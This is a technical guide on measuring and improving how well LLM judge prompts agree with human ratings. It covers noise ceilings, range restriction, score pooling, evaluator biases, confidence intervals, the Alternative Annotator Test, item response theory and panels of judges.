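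When an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it a 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't stated any astonishment. Another description, based on "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", said that someone had extensive experience as an educator. It got 2.22 from people and 5 from the judge. The judge's first score follows from Amazon's definition of faithfulness, so a judge that applied the definition more strictly might agree with people even less. Its second score looks like a mistake. Judges' scores also depend partly on standards outside the written criteria, so matching those criteria won't remove every difference.

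### Noise in the human ratings

Even when the judge and the raters have the same criterion in mind, inconsistent ratings lower the correlation between them. Statisticians describe a set of ratings by its reliability, the share of the variation that reflects stable differences between the responses rather than chance. It can be estimated as the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. If the errors are random and unrelated, then

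$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{human}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{judge}}}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that noise-free scores would have. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.7 for the people and 0.8 for the judge, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.56, or about 0.60.

A perfect judge has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, so its observed correlation is the square root of the human reliability. With a human reliability of 0.7, the ceiling is 0.84. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a way to estimate this ceiling when raters disagree more about some items than others.

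Averaging over more raters raises the ceiling. According to *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026), the highest possible correlation with the average of $n$ ratings is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of true quality across responses and $\sigma_e^2$ is the average variance of individual ratings around it. If the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 with one rater, 0.87 with three and 0.95 with ten.

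A judge may agree less with people on some criteria than on others because people disagree more with one another on those criteria, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges' scores correlated more strongly with people's on the criteria where people agreed more with one another, such as completeness and helpfulness.

These formulas don't account for errors that raters share. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a better model or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the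 description had made no difference to the quality of the work. A judge that sees only the work can't predict this effect, and averaging over more raters who read the same description doesn't remove it.

Morabito and colleagues also worry about the preference data behind public leaderboards. The risk is smaller where voters don't know which model wrote an answer, as on Chatbot Arena. Participants in the study rated a model as a whole, so ratings of single responses may also be less affected.

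### Reliable raters who measure something else

High reliability shows that raters are consistent, but they may be consistent about something other than what the judge scores. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with two groups of human raters. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each scored the same 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, using the same instructions. The table shows Pearson's r between average scores, except in the last column, which compares individual crowdworkers with the average of the other four.

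| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Noise in the crowd's ratings doesn't explain why the judge's correlation with them is only 0.03. The average ratings have a reliability of about 0.83, so a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.91, and correcting for the noise leaves the judge's correlation at 0.03. The experts' scores predict the crowd's no better than the judge's do, so the judge isn't the cause of the weak agreement. As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

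Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in each group's scores came from differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. It was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the criterion, and about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is what chance alone would produce. But the crowdworkers' scores varied from article to article more than chance would explain, so they were apparently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, perhaps their subject.

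Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts had also seen one another's scores before a second round of rating, so the two groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts are right. But the crowd's scores, however reliable, wouldn't help anyone rank summarisation systems.

### A narrow range of quality

A correlation also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Let $u$ be the spread (standard deviation) of human scores in the narrow set divided by their spread in a wider one. If the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same, a correlation of $r$ in the wide set becomes

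$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

in the narrow one. With $r = 0.7$ and half the spread ($u = 0.5$), this gives 0.35/√0.6325, or about 0.44. The judge's typical error hasn't changed, but it is now larger relative to the differences between responses. A team that tests its judge on deliberately varied responses and then uses it on the output of one good model should expect a drop of this kind.

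Noise and a narrow range of material can together make a good judge look weak. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.45, and the reliabilities on this test set are 0.7 for people and 0.9 for the judge. Correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.57. If the test set has half the spread of the material that the judge will eventually score, correcting for that too raises it to about 0.81. Because this figure depends on every assumption in the two formulas, it should not be reported as a result, but it is a reason to test the judge on more varied material.

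Pearson's r is undefined when a judge gives every response the same score, because it divides by the spread of the judge's scores. This happened in *BenGER*, where the judge gave 15 model-written legal solutions the same score on some parts of its rubric. The scores varied slightly more in the interview study, where Amazon's coherence metric gave 59 of 60 sentences the top score. The judge called a sentence coherent unless it found a contradiction or an error in reasoning, so it couldn't separate adequate interpretations from excellent ones.

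### Correlations across a handful of models

Han and colleagues also report strongly negative correlations. They averaged the judge's scores for each of the five models and compared them with the models' average human ratings. Spearman's rho with overall human quality was −0.53 for harmfulness and −0.87 for stereotyping. Both are scales on which a higher score is worse, so a negative correlation is what one would expect if harmful or stereotyped interpretations also tend to be poor ones. Here, however, the judge found almost nothing to object to:

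| Model | Human quality (1–5) | Stereotyping (1–5, higher is worse) | Flagged responses out of 712 that would produce this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.94 | 1.006 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 | 1.006 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 | 1.022 | 4 |
| Command R+ | 3.48 | 1.011 | 2 |

If each flagged response got the worst possible score, as the last column assumes, the correlation of −0.87 depends on eight responses out of 3,560. The harmfulness scores are identical except that Gemini's is 1.000, so Gemini's four flags account for the whole difference between −0.53 and −0.87.

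Han and colleagues may well be right to conclude that the two metrics are irrelevant to the quality of an interpretation, but a negative correlation is not evidence of that. If they had reversed the stereotyping scale, its correlation with overall human quality would have been +0.87, the highest of the five metrics. Coherence, which they recommend as the most useful, reached 0.67. Few people would choose a model for interpreting interviews by its stereotyping score, yet the evidence for coherence comes from the same five models.

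Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. A random ranking by the judge would give a rho of at least 0.9 or at most −0.9 in 10 of them, or 8% of the time. The study reports two correlations of 0.90 as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but that p-value comes from an approximation that is inaccurate for so few models. The researchers also calculated 20 such correlations. The human averages are noisy too, because they come from only 12 responses per model.

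*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. GPT-4o marked answers that 11 models had written to questions from Japan's national school tests. Across models, the share of answers that people marked correct and the share that GPT-4o marked correct had a correlation of 0.90 for science, 0.60 for mathematics and about zero for Japanese. The Japanese correlation fell to −0.60 when the researchers left out two open-weight models, but with nine models the 95% interval is roughly −0.90 to 0.11. Japanese had only four written questions, and most models got about one right according to the human raters. Takami and colleagues sensibly blame the small sample and narrow range of scores, and advise caution about using the judge for Japanese.

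### Pooling groups with different averages

Combining different kinds of responses can create a correlation that exists in none of them, or hide one that exists in all of them. Suppose people rate three poems 1, 2 and 3, and three programs 3, 4 and 5. The reward model gives the poems 3, 4 and 5, and the programs 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1 within each group but −0.2 over all six responses, because the model scores poems higher than people do and programs lower.

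Pooling answers to different questions can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. Over all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores that came with the data. Subtracting each question's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27.

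The overall correlation splits exactly into a part from differences between questions and a part from differences between answers to the same question:

$$r = \sqrt{B_j B_h}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{W_j W_h}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

$B$ and $W$ are the shares of variance between and within questions, for the judge ($j$) and the reference ($h$). Landesberg reports between-question shares of 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, which leaves 26% and 19% within questions. The second part is √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement on which questions tended to get good answers. This agreement doesn't help with choosing the best of four answers to one question, and GPT-5's choices achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

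The right figure depends on the purpose. Finding the questions that a chatbot handles badly requires looking at differences between questions, while picking the best draft requires looking at differences between drafts that answer the same question.

### Preferences for length, style and related models

Some weak agreement comes from the judge itself, when it rewards features that people don't value. The effect on the correlation depends on how those features are distributed in the test set. Suppose a judge's score is a response's quality plus twice its length, both in standard deviations. If $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and length, the judge's correlation with quality is

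$$r = \frac{1 + 2\rho}{\sqrt{5 + 4\rho}}$$

With the same bias, the judge's correlation is 0.76 when longer responses tend to be better ($\rho = 0.5$), 0.45 when length and quality are unrelated, and −0.12 when longer responses tend to be padded and poor ($\rho = -0.6$).

People often choose the longer response, as annotators did in about 70% of usable comparisons in the MT-Bench votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. This could be because the longer answers contained more of what people wanted, or because people are also biased towards length. Either way, a judge that favours length can match such votes well but fail where the long answers are padded.

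These biases vary widely in size between reward models. On a general test set, Fein and colleagues found a Spearman correlation between score and length of 0.61 for an older model, but only 0.27 for one of the best recent ones. They also tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, using only questions on which the model had scored the correct answer highest. When the user suggested a wrong answer, agreement scored higher in 24% to 63% of cases.

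Style is harder to isolate. Fein and colleagues measured how closely each response resembled a particular language model's writing by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and the reward model's score averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. A reward model with this bias could favour one system over another even if their answers were equally good.

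Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. A judge may score its own answers highly because they are better, so *Play Favorites* compares judges' scores with human scores for the same answers to estimate how much a judge favours itself and its model family.

A second judge is a poor way to detect these preferences, because both judges may share them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings, but correlated more strongly with each other. A shared bias could explain this, but so could noise in the human ratings, which lowers both judges' correlations with people without affecting their correlation with each other.

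### Where to look first

The order of the checks matters because one fault can look like another. For example, a reversed scale makes almost every response look like a disagreement about the criterion.

1. Check the sign. Have the judge score a few plainly excellent responses and a few plainly terrible ones. If the terrible ones get higher numbers, reverse the scores or correct the question.

2. Check the parsing. Read some raw outputs next to the scores that the program extracted, and count refusals separately from unreadable answers. In *JudgeSense*, a Claude Sonnet model refused about a quarter of the medical relevance questions, while most judges refused none. Providers mark refusals differently, so a program written for one provider may miss another's. Recording a missing answer as a zero can ruin a correlation, and dropping it can leave an unrepresentative set of items.

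3. Check the criterion. Tabulate the judge's scores against people's and read the largest disagreements. If many of them involve the same pair of scores and the same kind of response, the judge and the raters are probably applying different rules. Compare the prompt with the raters' guidelines to find out where they part.

4. Check the range and the groups. Plot both sets of scores. If nearly all the responses have the same score, or there are only a few of them, collect more varied material before changing the prompt. Then recalculate the correlation within each task or question.

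5. Check the human ceiling. A correlation of 0.60 is close to the limit if the ceiling is 0.65, but leaves plenty of room if it is 0.90. Also check that the human scores distinguish the things the judge is supposed to compare.

6. Check the judge. Pad some answers without adding content, swap their positions, or rewrite them in another model's style, and see whether the scores move. If they do, try an instruction that addresses the bias, then a different model. If they don't, and the earlier checks found nothing, the judge probably can't do the task well enough.

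## How can a judge prompt be validated against human ratings?

To validate a judge prompt, a team runs the judge on responses that people have also rated and measures how closely its ratings match theirs. The result applies only to that prompt, model, kind of material and group of raters, so a published benchmark can't replace this check. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench's chatbot comparisons and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can spot the objectively correct answer.

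Most studies that use an LLM judge do not check it against human ratings. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 (37%) compared it with people. Another 179 had both human and LLM evaluations but never compared them, although about three quarters of these had applied both to at least one shared criterion. Vaugrante and Hagendorff give a lower figure from the same paper, under 8% of the studies that used a judge, but this is a share of all 3,334 papers, including the many that used no judge.

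### Start from the decision

The right measure depends on what the scores are for. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers, uses LLM judges to flag bad responses among millions of messages a month. Analysts then read the flagged responses, so the company cares most about precision, the share of flags that point to a real failure. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports that precision was once 0.6%. The team softened the rubrics, chose a judge model separately for each check, and flagged a response only if repeated runs all failed it. Precision rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures. That set can't show how many milder failures the judges now miss. Because the results combine all three changes, they also don't show how much the new rubrics contributed.

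Precision also depends on how rare failures are. If a judge catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, 95% of its flags are right on a test set where half the responses are bad. In real use, where perhaps 1% are bad, only 15% of its flags are right. A team should write down the decision, the measure and the lowest acceptable value before it sees any results, because it may otherwise be tempted to report whichever measure came out best.

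### Items and raters

A random sample of a good chatbot's output contains few bad responses, so a lenient judge will look accurate on it. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a National University of Singapore project, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty school programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with rates like these would be right about 89% of the time if 90% of the feedback were correct, but only about 60% if half were.

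The sample should therefore contain more poor responses than occur naturally, such as ones from user complaints or weaker models. Deliberately damaged responses are easier to produce, but their faults may be cruder than real ones. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends a stratified human sample (one with a set number of items from each group) for every quality the judge scores. It also recommends reporting separately how often the judge is right on good items and on bad items. Those two rates can still hold when the mix of responses changes, but accuracy and correlation depend on the mix. Adding very good and very bad responses, for example, raises the correlation. To estimate accuracy or correlation in real use, the team has to weight each response by how common its kind is there.

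Raters and the judge should use the same guidelines and see the same material, and raters shouldn't see the judge's scores. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues trained raters on worked examples and required 80% accuracy in a pilot before the main task. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it can also exclude people who interpret the guidelines differently, so the remaining raters may agree with each other more than ordinary users would.

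When the total number of ratings is fixed, more ratings per item means fewer items. Suppose there are 600 ratings, a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, and the judge would have a correlation of 0.6 with noise-free ratings. Rating 600 items once each gives an observed correlation of about 0.42 by the noise formula given earlier, with a standard error (typical chance error) of 8% of that value. With three ratings on each of 200 items, the correlation is 0.52 and the standard error is 10%. With ten ratings on each of 60 items, the standard error is 15%. Single ratings are slightly more efficient for measuring the judge, but they can't be used to measure how well people agree with one another. Three ratings on each of 200 items make the human ceiling measurable with little loss of precision.

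### How uncertain is a correlation?

A correlation from a small sample can be far from its true value. The usual 95% interval comes from a transformation that makes the chance errors roughly bell-shaped:

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval for } z:\; z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.50$ on 100 items, $z$ is 0.549 and the margin is 0.199. Converting the two ends back gives an interval from 0.34 to 0.63. More items narrow it slowly:

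| Items | 95% interval for r = 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The formula assumes that the items are independent and the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Judges' scores often aren't bell-shaped, so many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new sample of the same size from their items, putting each item back after drawing it, and recalculate the correlation. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

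When several responses share a source, resampling should draw whole sources. Narayanan resampled entire news articles, each with its 16 summaries. The study of two local judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* resampled individual responses, although every question had three, so its confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

### Comparing two prompts

Two prompts being compared should judge the same items, and each bootstrap draw should include both prompts' scores for the items drawn. Suppose prompt A has a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings on 100 items and prompt B has 0.56. Their separate intervals, 0.34 to 0.63 and 0.41 to 0.68, overlap heavily, but the difference between the prompts can be estimated more precisely than this overlap suggests. Some items are hard under either prompt, and a draw that contains many of them lowers both correlations. Subtracting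 one correlation from the other within each draw cancels most of this shared variation.

If the two prompts' scores correlate at 0.9, the interval for the difference is about −0.01 to 0.13. Testing each prompt on a separate set of 100 items would give −0.14 to 0.26. With 200 shared items, the interval is 0.01 to 0.11, which is enough to conclude that B is better.

The local-judge study shows the same effect in real data. The interval for the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's scores and human ratings runs from 0.18 to 0.49. Adjusting for response length raised that correlation by only 0.024, yet the interval for the change, calculated on the same draws, runs from 0.006 to 0.051.

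### Why the winning prompt's score is too high

Trying many prompts on one sample and reporting the best score overstates how good the winner is. Imagine twenty prompts that all have a true correlation of 0.50 with people. On 100 items, each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.075, so some come out high by luck, and the winner is one of these. The average overstatement is roughly

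$$e_k \, s \, \sqrt{1-c}$$

where $s$ is the standard error, $c$ is the correlation between the prompts' chance errors, and $e_k$ is the average of the highest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for twenty). If the prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, $c$ is about 0.87 and the winner appears to have a correlation of 0.55. If they have a correlation of only 0.5, $c$ is about 0.39 and the winner appears to reach 0.61. It is no better than the other nineteen in either case.

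To validate a judge prompt, a team can split the human-rated items into two parts before writing any prompts, keeping all responses to one question in the same part. The team can use the first part freely to study where the judge and the human raters disagree, edit the wording and pick scored examples. It then runs the final prompt once on the second part and reports that result. If the team edits the prompt after seeing the result, it needs newly rated items for the next test.

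Researchers who compare many strategies can also correct for the number of comparisons. With the usual 5% threshold, forty comparisons produce two "significant" results on average even if no strategy works. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested nine bias-reduction strategies on five judges. Gains of 4.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for a Llama model looked significant on their own (p = 0.004 and 0.011), but not after the correction. Three gains of 7.3 to 11.5 points remained significant.

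### What to report

A useful report gives a correlation, a chance-corrected agreement and a signed bias, each with an uncertainty interval and the same figure between two human raters for comparison. The local-judge study includes most of this. Its two judges, both small and now old models, scored each of 300 answers from a tiny GPT-2 model three times on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
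|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson's r with people (95% interval) | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Signed bias, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |

A team that checked only repeat agreement would have picked Llama, the judge that matched people less well on every other measure. There were also large differences between tasks that the average did not show. Llama's correlation was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics.

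Noise in the human ratings can't explain the weak match, because the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. That is remarkably high for opinions on a 100-point scale. The raters may have found it easy to tell the tiny model's good answers from its bad ones, but such a high correlation is also a reason to check that they worked independently.

For the kappa test in *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations a judge's average kappa with the raters lies from the human average:

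$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Of the 27 judges that passed, Han and colleagues call 23 "human-like" because $z$ is between −1 and 1, and the other four "super-consistent" because it is above 1. The second label means little in practice, since those four had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, at most 0.012 above the human figure of 0.801. Some published values of $z$ also don't fit the formula. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, just below the human figure, but a $z$ of +0.61. They mention a human average that varies with the model in the group, which may explain the mismatch. The kappas are easier to interpret than $z$.

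Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. According to a trade-press report, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it advises teams to run the judge repeatedly on the same output, compare it with human experts using chance-corrected measures, and use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by comparing different models. Of these steps, only the comparison with experts can show that a judge matches people.

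### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, which even a precise correlation doesn't settle. The test checks whether the judge matches a group of annotators (people who label or rate items) about as well as a member of the group does. It needs at least three annotators and roughly 50 to 100 items.

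1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana. For each item, measure how well her answer matches those of the remaining annotators, and how well the judge's answer matches them. For labels, this is the share of those annotators who gave the same label. For ratings, it is the typical distance from their ratings.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matched them at least as well as Ana did, and the share on which Ana matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count towards both.
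3. Allow for cost. Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, subtract an allowance $\varepsilon$ from Ana's share. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Test whether the judge's share is larger than Ana's reduced share by more than chance would explain. With $d = 1$ for an item where Ana matched better, −1 where the judge did and 0 for a tie, the test statistic is $t = (\bar d - \varepsilon)/(s/\sqrt{n})$, where $\bar d$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of $d$. A strongly negative $t$ favours the judge.
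5. Do the same for every other annotator.
6. Correct for multiple tests. With $m$ annotators, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the $i$-th with $0.05\,i \,/\, \big(m(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m)\big)$. Find the largest p-value that is within its threshold. The judge beats that annotator and all those with smaller p-values.
7. The winning rate is the share of annotators that the judge beats. A judge with a winning rate of at least 0.5 passes.

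Here is an invented example with three experts and 100 items:

| Left out | Judge matched better | Person matched better | Tie | p-value | Threshold | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 20 | 62 | 0.002 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Ben | 15 | 20 | 65 | 0.006 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Cleo | 12 | 28 | 60 | 0.26 | 0.027 | No |

The winning rate is 2/3, so the judge passes, even though it was the worse match more often than the better one when compared with each of the three people. Passing means the judge is not much worse than a person, given what it saves. If the annotators had been crowdworkers, with an allowance of 0.1, the p-values would be 0.10, 0.20 and 0.83, and the same judge would lose to all three. Because the allowance can decide the outcome, a team should set it before running the test.

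### What the test found for four prompting techniques

Calderon and colleagues tried plain instructions, four scored examples, step-by-step reasoning, and an ensemble that took the majority answer across models and prompts. The table gives average winning rates for repeated samples of three annotators and 100 items from two of their five datasets. Annotators had rated news summaries in one dataset and assessed chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers in the other.

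| Judge | Summaries: plain | Summaries: examples | Summaries: reasoning | Support: plain | Support: examples | Support: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that examples improved nearly all the judges holds for the summaries but is too strong overall. With examples, the judge's share from step 2, averaged over annotators, rose in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, fell in five and stayed the same in two. On the emotional-support task, the same technique made Gemini Flash pass and GPT-4o fail. Reasoning made performance worse in 45% of cases, and the ensemble did no better than examples alone.

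These models are now old, but *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones on 20 datasets. Its version of the test doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly resamples the items, picks three human ratings for each, and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (one minus Krippendorff's alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

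The prompting technique made only a modest difference. Judges passed in 41.3% of cases with an ensemble, 37.3% with plain instructions, and 35.3% with either examples or reasoning. GEPA, which rewrites prompts automatically, didn't help the open models the researchers tried it on. The task mattered far more. With reasoning prompts, every judge passed on restaurant reviews, while none passed on four other datasets.

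If a judge counts as passing when any of its prompts passes, the pass rate rises to 47.3%. Some of that increase may be real, because different prompts suit different models. The rest is selection bias, because the researchers chose the best prompt using the same items they tested it on.

### Diagnosing a judge with item response theory

The measures so far show how far a judge is from people but not why. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* borrows a method from exam design, where statisticians separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, each response has a hidden quality $\theta_j$, and each version $p$ of the judge prompt has its own way of turning quality into scores. The probability that response $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ is

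$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more has a 50% probability, so a strict prompt has high thresholds. The slope $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the scores separate good responses from bad ones. For a response one unit above the threshold for a 4, the probability of a 4 or more is 88% with a slope of 2 but 62% with a slope of 0.5.

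The method first tests the judge without human ratings, using the original prompt and versions of it with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. One measure is how much the spread of quality among responses with the same score varies between versions, and the researchers accept a variation of up to 10%. The other is reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, which should be above 0.7. Only judges that pass both checks are then compared with human raters.

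The two checks point to different repairs. GPT-4o's ratings of summary coherence had a reliability of 0.94 but a variation of 29%, which suggests a problem with the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 rated the summaries' consistency with the source, the variation was only 7% but reliability was 0.55, so rewording the prompt probably wouldn't help. Low reliability can also come from the data being rated. All seven models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on the yes/no question of whether a dialogue reply was understandable. If nearly every reply was understandable, there was little difference between replies for any judge to detect.

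The comparison with people is weaker. It measures how far the judge's distribution of quality estimates is from the human one, without checking whether they agree on each response. If people estimate the quality of four responses as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge estimates 4, 3, 2 and 1, the distance is zero although the correlation is −1. The method can help explain a poor result, but it can't replace a correlation or a kappa.

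### Are human ratings a good enough standard?

Critics can reasonably object that human ratings are a poor standard. In Narayanan's study, the experts' and crowdworkers' scores for the same summaries were almost uncorrelated, so a judge could not match both groups. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers on long-form text generation and found that many leave unclear what people rated, how they rated it, and who the raters were. Studies that used human ratings to check LLM judges were not obviously better documented.

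Developers trust a judge's scores because they are supposed to stand in for human judgement, and only human judgements can test whether they do. When an answer is right or wrong regardless of opinion, such as whether code runs, the correct answer is a better standard. In other cases, doubts about human ratings are a reason to collect better ones rather than skip validation. Researchers should say who the raters were and publish the rating guidelines and individual ratings.

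Omar and colleagues provide some evidence that agreement with people can reflect accuracy. In one of their datasets, which contains small photographs with known correct labels, the average annotator labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

That result depends on the raters usually being right. Comparing a judge with people can't detect an error that all the raters share, and when raters barely agree, passing is weak evidence that the judge is good. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, even a judge that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so they advise using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could deliberately choose weak annotators to make a judge look good.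 Reporting how well the annotators agree makes such a choice easier to spot.

### When to validate again

A team should validate a judge prompt again when it changes the judge model, the scale, the criteria or the examples, and when the judge starts scoring a new kind of material or its scores are used for a different decision. A change to the raters' guidelines also calls for new validation, because the old ratings then reflect a different standard. A lightly reworded prompt may not need full validation if only the average score matters, but it does if the judge accepts or rejects individual responses.

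Scores can also change between identical runs. *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* (Siegel, 2025) reports that Scale AI saw results on identical tests swing by as much as 15% from one day to the next. Siegel attributes this to providers processing many customers' requests together, combined with models that use only some of their parts for each request. Repeat runs should therefore be spread over several days, since runs made within one hour may miss such swings.

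A small fixed set of rated items lets a team check a judge regularly with little effort. If the judge normally repeats 95% of its verdicts, about five in 100 will change between runs, and ten or more will change by chance less than 3% of the time. If ten or more do change, the team should validate the judge again. The team shouldn't use this set to choose prompts, because the prompts would gradually become tuned to it. A fixed set also can't show that users have started asking different questions, so people need to rate a fresh sample of real responses from time to time.

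## Can combining prompts or recalibrating scores raise agreement?

If validation shows that a judge agrees poorly with people, a developer can reword the prompt by hand, combine several verdicts on each response, convert the scores with a formula fitted to human ratings, or have software search for a better prompt. Combining verdicts mainly reduces random errors, while a conversion formula corrects a consistent shift in the scores.

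### When averaging helps

Suppose a judge scores a response with $k$ different prompts. Each score has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average score then has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

With five prompts and uncorrelated errors ($\rho = 0$), the average has a fifth of the error variance of a single score. With $\rho = 0.5$, it still has 60%, and no number of prompts can bring it below 50%. With $\rho = 1$, averaging changes nothing. If every prompt leads the judge to favour long answers, the average will have the same bias.

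The formula also applies to panels of different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their labels were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Nine such models are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, or 2.2, independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or 2.6. The panel's majority label matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But identifying the best model requires human labels, and the panel did beat its average member, which matched the human majority on 67.5% of items in the first dataset.

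Panels can bring scores much closer to people's when single judges are weak. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models rate 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, and compared the ratings with the average of two human raters, with a held-out third rater as the human baseline. They report angles, which this table converts to correlations by taking the cosine:

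| Criterion | One judge | Five judges, averaged | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Free of hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Linguistically acceptable | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

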